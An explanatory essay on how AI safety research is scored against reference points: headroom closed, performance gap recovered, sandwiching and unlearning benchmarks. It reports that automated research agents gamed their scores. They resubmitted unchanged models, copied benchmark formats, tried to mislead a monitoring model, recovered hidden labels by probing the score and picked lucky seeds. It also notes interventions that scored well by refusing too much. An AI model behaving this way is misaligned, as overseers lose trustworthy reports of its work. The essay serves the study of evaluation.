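If a perfect score is 1, an intervention that raises a model's score from 0.5 to 0.9 closes 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 80%, of the headroom. An intervention that changes nothing closes 0%, and one that makes the model worse has a negative percentage. When the score is one minus the failure rate, the percentage of headroom closed is also the percentage of failures that the intervention removes. In this example, the failure rate falls from 50% to 10%, a reduction of 80%.

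Measuring progress towards a perfect score makes results from different starting points easier to compare. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) judged an automated system for repairing safety failures by the failure rates of the models it repaired. A final rate of 5% is an excellent result for a model that began at 60%, but a poor one for a model that began at 6%.

Headroom closed also magnifies chance errors when the baseline is high. A model that scores 0.9 on 200 cases has a margin of error of about four percentage points. That margin is 8% of the headroom if the baseline was 0.5, but about 40% if the baseline was 0.9.

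### A test on ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used the headroom closed metric to test whether AI agents can do safety research. It covered ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), had given agents a different problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

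Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed an intervention, described it in a short paper, trained the target model and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. The agents could see one another's results and code. Each intervention was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

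Three to five benchmarks determined the score for each failure. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks and the untreated model's score on each, but never saw the test cases. They could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code before each run to enforce this. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. It had to test the same kind of behaviour with different material. For deception, a test of lying on instruction would not qualify, because the scored benchmarks test lying under pressure, and an intervention that reduces one may not reduce the other.

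Chen and colleagues included a benchmark only if the untreated model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. A model that scores above 0.9 has too little room to improve. A score near zero may mean that the model lacks an ability the test requires, in which case better behaviour alone can't raise the score. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 separately graded cases, and the average was about 200. The minimum is low, since a score of 0.5 on 25 cases has a margin of error of about 0.2.

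The team also read about 25 test cases and 25 replies from each benchmark. They checked that the labels were correct, that the replies showed the intended failure rather than confusion about the task, and that the benchmark differed enough from others for the same failure. Each benchmark also had to run within about 30 minutes. For each failure, they then chose the eligible model with the most room to improve. All the target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

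### Combining benchmarks with a geometric mean

To get one score per failure, the study took the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each benchmark. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three values multiplied together. If an intervention closes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of the headroom, the ordinary average is 0.60 but the geometric mean is 0.42. If an intervention brings no improvement on just one of the benchmarks, its score for that failure is zero.

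This gives the agents a strong reason to work on the weakest result. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 would lift the score from 0.42 to 0.52, while raising the 0.9 to 1 would lift it only to 0.43. But the score is just as sensitive to errors in measuring the weakest result. If the team measured 0.02 instead of the true 0.1, the score would fall to 0.24. On a benchmark with a baseline of 0.5, a measurement error of only four percentage points would cause this drop.

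The table gives the score of the best intervention for each failure.

| Failure | What the untreated model does | Target model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
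| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
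| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of keeping to the truth | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The benchmarks differ from one failure to the next, and often the target model does too, so the figures don't show that reward hacking is easier to cure than sycophancy. The figure for sycophancy is low even though the best intervention closed about 68% of the headroom on a benchmark of feedback on users' work. It closed 33% on a second benchmark, and the geometric mean of all three is 26%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third. The ordinary average would be about 36%.

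### Whether the gains carried over

For all ten failures, the top-ranked intervention also beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then chose whichever of the leading interventions for each failure scored best on the hidden benchmark. They applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

They had used the hidden benchmark to make that choice, so they needed a test they had not used for selection. They chose Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the target. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Models with the chosen interventions did better than the untreated models on almost every type of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

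The size of the improvement varied a good deal. In the three-turn audit for prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the distance to a perfect rating of 1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of that distance, although the same intervention had closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks. The audit is stricter because it rates only the worst moment, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a reader who saw only the benchmark result would expect a much more honest model than the audit found.

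Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked interventions for these two failures. For deception, a mid-ranked intervention was rated 5.4, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked intervention was rated 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Most of the improvement in the audit therefore came in the lower half of the ranking, and higher benchmark scores added little after that. The model may have nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or models this small may be close to the safest behaviour they can learn in 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues add that four interventions per failure are too few to distinguish a real plateau from slow, steady progress. At the bottom of the ranking, an intervention with a slightly positive benchmark score worsened the deception rating to 8.1.

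Using several benchmarks made a large difference. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best intervention closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on the two other benchmarks from the main experiment. It also closed 69.4% on the benchmark used as the hidden test, so anyone relying on that test alone would have wrongly concluded that the intervention worked generally.

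A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but when Chen and colleagues tried each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not trained for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. Interventions could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing too much. On HarmBench, the interventions that the team rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those it accepted.

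### Cheating by the agents

A monitoring model read the record of every run, including the agents' written reasoning, and a second review confirmed the suspicious cases. This process flagged 39 of 1,601 interventions (2.4%), some for more than one reason. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, in ten it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewing model about a forbidden step. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that scored well by chance, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none supplied a result in the table.

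The 2.4% counts only detected cheating, and detection depended partly on agents writing down what they were doing. Anthropic's summary of the study, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, expresses cautious optimism that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, were less reassuring. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. Even when they did not cheat, agents often misunderstood the purpose of the score.

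### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety to propose interventions. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The team implemented every idea, trained the target model with it using three different random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' interventions. The agents' best intervention beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

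That average includes two failures, reward hacking and social bias, on which every human idea scored zero, so the agents had very little to beat. On a third failure, power seeking, the only human idea closed 23% of the headroom but failed the capability check. The agents passed that figure after 3.5 hours. On the other four failures, they needed 8.6 hours on average.

The size of the agents' lead depends on the human result used for comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents averaged 85% on deception across the best interventions from several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20%. An idea gets zero if it fails on a single benchmark. In the same summary, Anthropic describes the agents' best method as 20% better than the best human proposal. Since the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap in the main run, the best human proposal must have closed about 68%.

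The researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 interventions per failure and built on the ones that worked. Picking the best of so many noisy scores raises the agents' result further. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the experiment as a direct comparison.

There is some evidence that revision mattered more than the original idea. The best human idea for deception and the agents' winning intervention both centre on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea and revised it freely did about as well as agents that had chosen their own starting point.

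The evidence for the agents is stronger on cost. Five agents working for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, would cost $960, not counting the GPUs. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

### What the capability check missed

An intervention could win only if it passed a capability check of 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tests. A treated model failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three fell entirely below the untreated model's.

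This rule can miss quite large losses in capability. Suppose the untreated model scores 80% on 200 questions, with a margin of error of 5.5 points, and the treated model scores 68%, with a margin of 6.5. The two intervals just touch, so the treated model passes despite a 12-point drop. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check generally misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They say it can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

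Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, including drops of 9.5 to 12.0 points on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. Each drop is small enough to pass the check, but together they are hard to attribute to chance. If the interventions had no effect on instruction-following, the probability of ten falls would be about one in 1,024. The true probability is somewhat higher because some failures share a target model and therefore any error in its baseline. General knowledge held up on eight of the ten failures. The intervention that closed 96% of the headroom on reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

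A search also tends to select interventions that do about as much damage as a check allows. If stronger training makes a model safer but worse at following instructions, the highest-scoring intervention that passes the check will often only just pass.

The check could have been stricter with the same questions, because two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. In the example above, a direct test of the difference would detect a drop of about 8.5 points, and comparing the two models question by question would usually detect a smaller one. Such a test might have rejected several of the winners. Chen and colleagues originally described general capability as preserved in the study's abstract, but changed this to "largely preserving" in a revised version.

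### Whether 1 is really the optimum

Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly in response to a warning about AI agents that do safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research. The risk is greatest where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. The first version of the August study answered that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The revised version refers only to evaluations specified in advance. This wording is more accurate because people also make mistakes when they write and label benchmarks.

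Wrong labels lower the highest score that a well-behaved model can get. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that behaves perfectly will score 0.95. An intervention that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 then closes 89% of the gap to the highest score a well-behaved model can get (0.4 ÷ 0.45), rather than the 80% calculated from a perfect score of 1. A model that scores 1 on such a benchmark must have matched the errors too, perhaps because the answers were in its training data. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies lowers the highest possible score for a well-behaved model in the same way.

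Reading 25 test cases isn't enough to rule out labelling errors. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing none of them. A sample without errors only excludes error rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. At an error rate of 11%, an intervention could raise the score from 0.5 to 0.89, the highest that correct answers can get, and the formula would still put the headroom closed at only 78%. To estimate the ceiling properly, a host would have to recheck a few hundred labels and report the remaining uncertainty.

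An incorrect ceiling, like the weak references that Huang and colleagues discuss, rescales every intervention's result on a benchmark by the same factor. This can change the ranking under the ordinary average, but not under the geometric mean as long as every intervention improves every benchmark. Suppose intervention A closes 60% of the headroom on one benchmark and 30% on a second, while B closes 40% and 48%. A has the higher average, 45% against 44%. If both baselines are 0.5 and the second benchmark's true ceiling is 0.9 rather than 1, the results on that benchmark become 37.5% for A and 60% for B, and B has the higher average, 50% against 48.75%. The geometric mean ranks B first in both cases.

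The ceiling still matters when people use the percentage of headroom closed to judge how much work remains. The 60% still open on hallucination could come from behaviour that better training would correct, wrong labels, or passages that a model with 3 billion parameters can't understand, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

A perfect safety score may also be out of reach for a model that has to stay useful. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a larger model, to improve its Petri ratings on ten kinds of failure at once. A geometric mean over all ten ratings would have been zero if any one of them failed to improve. Chen and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean over only the ratings that improved, and multiplied it by the share of the ten that improved. For example, if nine ratings each closed 40% of their headroom, the score would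 be 0.9 × 40%, or 36%.

The best intervention that passed every check scored 21.6%. Another scored 48.0%, but the team rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Every intervention that scored between the two failed the same check. The difference was much smaller on Qwen2.5-72B, where the best accepted intervention scored 38.7% and the best one rejected only for excessive refusal scored 42.8%.

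As Chen and colleagues point out, 21.6% is only the best result the agents had found after a week, and a better intervention might score higher without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The true optimum under that constraint is therefore somewhere between 21.6% and 100%, and nobody has proved an upper bound below 100%.

### A released model as the reference

In the study's final experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose data to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the headroom in a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%, a reference score that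 a real system had attained.

The agent closed 65% of the headroom to a perfect score, which makes the problem look about two thirds solved. The company's own training, which produced the released model, closed 72%, so the agent achieved about 90% (65 ÷ 72) of that improvement. The second figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether an agent could take over some of this training, because it compares the agent with the method the developer would otherwise use. The released model's score also shows that at least 7 of the agent's missing 35 points were attainable, but nobody knows how many of the other 28 are.

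The released model is a weaker reference for judging safety itself. Its 72% isn't an optimum, since a later model could well exceed it. The agent also chose its data using results from the same audit that produced the final comparison, while Anthropic's training had to address failures outside the ten, such as political bias. Two models with similar scores on this audit could therefore differ considerably in how safe they are to use.

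## Measuring progress towards a model trained with better information

Anthropic's released model was a convenient reference because it already existed. Researchers can also build a reference by training another copy of the target model with information that the tested method is not allowed to use. For example, they might train the reference model on correct labels but provide only unreliable ones for the method. The reference model's score then shows how well the target model can perform when trained with better information.

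The best-known measure of this kind comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could train AI systems that surpass them at a task, when people could give such systems only flawed feedback. To study this with existing models, they put a small model in the place of the people:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
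2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, mistakes included, and the team trained a large model on those labels. This is the tested model.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They call its score the strong ceiling.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the tested model covers:

PGR = (tested model − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

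If the weak supervisor scores 60, the large model trained on correct labels scores 80 and the tested model scores 74, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70. If headroom is instead measured from 60 to a perfect score of 100, the tested model closes only 14 ÷ 40, or 35%, of it. The second figure is lower because it includes the 20 points between 80 and 100, which the large model didn't gain with correct labels.

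A large model that copied its supervisor perfectly would also copy its mistakes, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model already knows a lot about many tasks, so the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. With models from the GPT-4 family, plain training on weak labels often recovered more than half the gap on 22 language tasks when the tested model was large. It usually recovered only about 10% on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. The team then changed the training to reinforce the large model's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest tested model, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

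### Small gaps and scores above 1

PGR becomes very unstable when the two reference scores are close together. If the supervisor scores 78, the ceiling is 80 and the tested model scores 79, PGR is 0.5. A random change of one point in the tested model's score would move PGR to 0 or 1. If the reference scores were 20 points apart, the same change would move PGR by only 0.05.

Errors in the reference scores matter as well, but published error bars can leave them out. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 77.5%, plus or minus 0.9 points, and a PGR of 0.421, plus or minus 0.042, for one model. These figures imply a gap of about 21 points between supervisor and ceiling, and 0.9 ÷ 21 is about 0.042. The PGR's error bar therefore reflects only the error in the tested model's accuracy and leaves out any error in the supervisor and ceiling scores.

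The weak supervisor sometimes scores higher than the ceiling, which makes PGR meaningless. With a supervisor at 82 and a ceiling of 80, a tested model that scores 81 gets a PGR of 0.5, although it is worse than its supervisor. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases.

Comparing PGR across supervisors can also mislead. In the example with a ceiling of 80, replacing the supervisor that scores 60 with one that scores 70 might raise the tested model's score from 74 to 76. PGR would fall from 0.70 to 0.60, even though the model had improved. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between supervisors gave no meaningful insight, and used accuracy instead.

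PGR can exceed 1 because the ceiling is the score of one model trained in one particular way. A better training method may get more out of weak labels than an ordinary method gets out of correct ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a case on mathematics problems where the supervisor scored 11.4%, the ceiling was 19.6% and the tested model scored 21.8%, a PGR of 1.27. This was the highest PGR among 20 combinations of settings, so luck probably helped. Seven of the 20 beat the ceiling, but all seven were compared with the same ceiling score, so one poor training run for the reference model could have raised all seven PGRs.

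The correctly supervised model is therefore a reference, not a proven optimum, and the fair way to train it depends on the method being tested. Burns and colleagues tried an extra step in which the large model first learned to write the replies it would later judge. Because this step also improved models trained on correct labels, they recalculated the ceiling with it included. In the example above, suppose such a step raises the tested model from 74 to 78 and the ceiling from 80 to 84. PGR would be 0.90 against the old ceiling but is 0.75 against the new one. Even with the higher ceiling, the step raised PGR on the ChatGPT replies by roughly 10 to 20 points.

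When the test material differs from the training material, it also matters which subject area the correct labels come from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to judge replies in one area and tested them in others. In the original area, the best weakly supervised method beat the ceiling set by training on correct labels by 0.11 points on average. In new areas, it fell 5.45 points short of models trained on correct labels from those areas. But models trained on correct labels from the original area also fell 5.22 points short, so weak supervision accounts for only about 0.23 points of the shortfall.

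A high PGR doesn't show that weak supervision was worth using, because someone with a few hundred correct labels could train the strong model on those directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second comparison, with a strong model trained on the limited correct labels. If that model makes fewer errors, it is the better choice, and it usually costs less.

### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

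Wen and colleagues used PGR to test whether AI agents could do this kind of research on their own. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion). They chose this pair because the gap between the two was large, the small model did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

The researchers built three datasets, each with yes-or-no labels. In one, the model judged which of two chat replies was better. In the other two, it judged whether a piece of code was correct or whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. Each dataset had two test sets, one similar to the training material and one less familiar. For coding, the less familiar problems were also harder.

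Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat dataset, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same dataset for five more days and reached 0.97, nearly the score of the model trained on correct labels. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

Each agent had its own workspace and a different, vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and could read the others' findings and code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result.

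Several of the agents' methods used signs of a correct answer that don't depend on labels. One, with a PGR of 0.93, used the fact that a model's preference between two replies shouldn't depend on which it reads first. It trained the model until its preferences were confident and the same in either order, then combined the answers of 16 models trained this way. Combining models often raises accuracy by itself, so the fairest ceiling for this method would also combine 16 models. A simpler method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept half the training examples, favoring those whose weak labels matched the labels of examples that the strong model represents as similar.

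The 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new chat data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a tuning set.

They therefore applied two of the agents' methods to the mathematics and coding datasets, adjusting only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

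A trial on a production model was less successful. The team applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data on which replies people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. They suspect the cause was how they asked the model for its preferences, since they tried only one simple format. A single trial can't rule out that the agents' methods work at this scale, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

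### Why a limit on submissions did not stop cheating

The agents also raised their scores in ways unrelated to learning from a weak supervisor. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to pick it. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which model had written each program and which models tended to write correct ones. The team therefore used only the chat dataset for the main search.

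Other tricks exploited the scoring system. An agent could train many versions of a model that differed only in their random seed, keep the one that happened to score highest, and use it to train the next generation. For the five test examples they were least sure of, agents also recovered the hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up or down.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The less familiar test sets didn't expose all of the tricks, because some patterns in the mathematics and coding data also held there. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

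Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and went back to the same tricks. Recovering five labels takes only a few submissions, and running a program to see whether it works takes none. A limit of ten would also hold back honest research, because an agent would have to work for days between scores.

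Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test agents' ideas on entirely separate datasets. Chen and colleagues did this in their August study with hidden benchmarks. A host could also report scores less precisely, for example by rounding them to the nearest whole percentage point. On a test with 2,000 questions, one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, so an agent would rarely see the effect in a rounded score. But rounding would not stop an agent from using a shortcut that works on most of the questions.

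### Experts as the reference

Burns and colleagues replaced people with a small model, which makes experiments fast but leaves open whether people would do as well. An earlier design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it into a plan for experiments in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

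The name comes from choosing a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable results out of the model without help from experts or their writing. They might question a model about medicine, for example, without a doctor or a medical textbook. When they believe they have succeeded, the experts judge the results. If the results are not reliable, the researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment. The aim is a method that non-experts can trust at the first attempt, so that it would still be usable where no experts exist.

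Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school and professional subjects. The other used questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story.

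| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Group vote of participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants who used the model did better than the model alone or unaided participants. With expert performance as the strong ceiling in the PGR formula, access to the model closed 55% of the gap between unaided participants and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY.

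The reference for the MMLU percentage is weak because the 90% is a guess at what a committee of experts would score. If real experts scored 85%, the participants would have closed 65% of the gap. The QuALITY reference comes from people who answered without the time limit, so their better information was the rest of the story.

The experiment was also small, with 100 questions in each condition and four participants per task. Each task began with five participants, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each who scored far higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Such people don't fit the design because they outperform the model, but excluding them makes it harder to see cases in which the model doesn't help.

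Participants often trusted wrong answers, which is a more serious problem for oversight. On MMLU, 84 of the 100 group-vote answers had the highest possible confidence, and about 16 of those were wrong. On QuALITY, 89 answers did, and about 11 of those were wrong. Participants saw the correct answer after each question. This feedback barely improved their scores over time, but it meant they never had to decide for themselves whether a strategy was reliable enough to use.

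Sandwiching works on a task only while experts are better at it than the model. As models improve, researchers need new tasks and rarer experts, and for some abilities they may eventually find no expert who is better than the model.

### Models that never saw the data

A reference can also come from withholding information. Machine unlearning tries to remove particular data or knowledge from a model after training, such as a private person's details or instructions for making a weapon. The natural reference is a model trained in the same way but without that data. Its developers have the advantage of knowing from the start what to leave out, while the unlearning method has to undo training that has already happened.

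Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark around this idea. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. The task is to make a model trained on all 200 forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, using computation proportional to the number of questions it has to forget.

Their measure of forget quality compares the treated model with the reference in five steps:

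1. The researchers train one model on all 200 authors and apply the unlearning method to it. They train the reference model only on the authors it is supposed to remember.
2. For each question about a forgotten author, they take a reworded correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. If the correct answer is that the author writes historical fiction, a wrong one might be that she writes romance.
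3. They divide the average probability that a model gives to the wrong answers by the probability it gives to the correct one, after adjusting for length. This is the truth ratio. A model that remembers the author might give 0.12 and 0.60, a ratio of 0.2. One that has never heard of her might give 0.30 to both, a ratio of 1.
4. They collect the ratios from both models and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. If 65% of the treated model's ratios are below 0.5, compared with 40% of the reference model's, the difference at that point is 0.25.
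5. They calculate the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. A value near 0 shows that the two models differ, and a high value means that the test found no clear difference.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried achieved a forget quality above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling two distributions different, on the smallest forget set. Some did on larger sets, but only by making the model unusable. Later in 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest set.

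A score of 0.99 is less conclusive than it looks, because a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on how much the models differ. On the smallest set, which has 40 questions, a largest difference of 0.25 gives a p-value of about 0.16, which passes. On the largest set, which has 400, the same difference gives a p-value of about 3 in 100 billion. A high value on a small set may only mean that the test could not detect a difference.

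### Later tests of forgetting

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined TOFU with two other unlearning benchmarks and tested the metrics themselves. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 on similar material without them, then checked how well each metric distinguished the two groups. The truth ratio did best, ranking a model with the knowledge above one without it about 95% of the time. It was less reliable when models that had undergone unlearning were retrained on the forgotten facts. These models tended to recover the facts much faster than the reference model learned them, which suggests that some of the knowledge had remained. The most reliable metric overall was extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to be given to complete the rest.

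They also compared eight unlearning methods. The table shows three of them, and higher scores are better in every column. The privacy score depends on how closely a model resembles the reference when someone tests whether it was trained on the data.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
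| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

GradDiff seems to leave a model far worse at questions about the removed data than a reference model that was never trained on it. This is a privacy failure, because unusually bad answers about one person show that somebody removed that person's data. SimNPO's forgetting score almost matches the reference model's, which is the right target.

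The combined score, a harmonic mean, keeps rising as a model forgets more, even past the reference model's level, so it doesn't treat the reference as the target. A method that scored 0.60 for forgetting, 0.90 for privacy and 0.95 for usefulness would have a combined score of 0.78, well above the reference model's 0.58, even though a perfect method would resemble the reference more closely. A benchmark meant to measure how well models match the reference should score their distance from it in both directions.

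Researchers still use TOFU widely, often with extra measures. *KUDA* (2026) uses a version that also checks the meaning and factual accuracy of replies, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds scores for leakage and auditability, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) adds grading by a language model. The statistical score in *UnlearningSoup* is the root mean square of erasure and retention, each scored out of 10, which rewards lopsided results. A model that forgot everything would get 10 for erasure and 0 for retention, and its combined score of 7.1 would beat that of a model with 7 for both. A harmonic mean would avoid this by giving the first model zero.

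The tests so far examine what a model writes or the probability it assigns to an answer. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of 398 models that had unlearned TOFU authors. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the answer, and kept only the questions where the model's response didn't reveal it. They then translated this activity into words and checked whether the author's name, or part of it, was among the ten strongest candidates. On their scale, 0 is the reference model's level and 1 is the level before unlearning.

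In 85% of the models, the name was easier to find than in the reference model, and in 73% the difference was statistically clear. The typical model trained to reply that it didn't know scored 1.00, so the name was no harder to find inside it than before the training. The median score for a method called NPO was 0.00.

Song and colleagues then retrained some of the models on a few forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores generally recovered more knowledge, and recovered it faster, although the scores couldn't predict which facts would return. Training models specifically to lower the score did lower it, but the models recovered more knowledge afterwards. The training had hidden knowledge from this particular test. Song and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to check models, not to train them.

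### Objections to the retrained reference

The most practical objection to a retrained reference is the compute it requires. TOFU's reference takes little compute because the researchers add the invented authors at the end of training, with at most 4,000 questions. If the unwanted data were part of a large model's original training, they would have to repeat that training without it for each new set of data to remove. Unlearning exists to avoid this retraining. Anyone who had trained the reference model could also use it instead of the treated one. The retrained reference is therefore mainly useful in small experiments, whose results may not hold for larger models.

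Retrained models also differ from one another. Maini and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same retained data with different random seeds can give different probabilities to the same answer. This is one reason they compare distributions of truth ratios instead of raw probabilities. With a single reference model, some of the difference between it and the treated model could still be due to chance. An earlier competition on unlearning recommended more than 500 copies of each model, which Maini and colleagues consider impractical for language models. A small benchmark could train five or ten reference models and check whether the treated model differs from them more than they differ from each other.

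The reference model may be the wrong target when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. A model trained without a thousand papers on a virus might still infer much of their content from textbooks and related research. Matching that model would show that the papers no longer influence the treated model, but not that the treated model is safe. Dorna and colleagues also note that some benchmarks of hazardous knowledge don't define which training data a model should forget, so the reference model can't be specified.

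For hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, *TULIP* (2026) instead targets accuracy close to 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, which is what guessing would achieve. A model retrained without the hazardous papers might well score higher, since general knowledge of biology helps to eliminate wrong answers. Knowing less than the retrained model helps to prevent harm, but it is a fault when the aim is to hide whose data was removed. Song and colleagues' results suggest that guessing-level accuracy isn't enough for safety, because a model can stop giving answers that it could quickly relearn.

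### Who holds the better information

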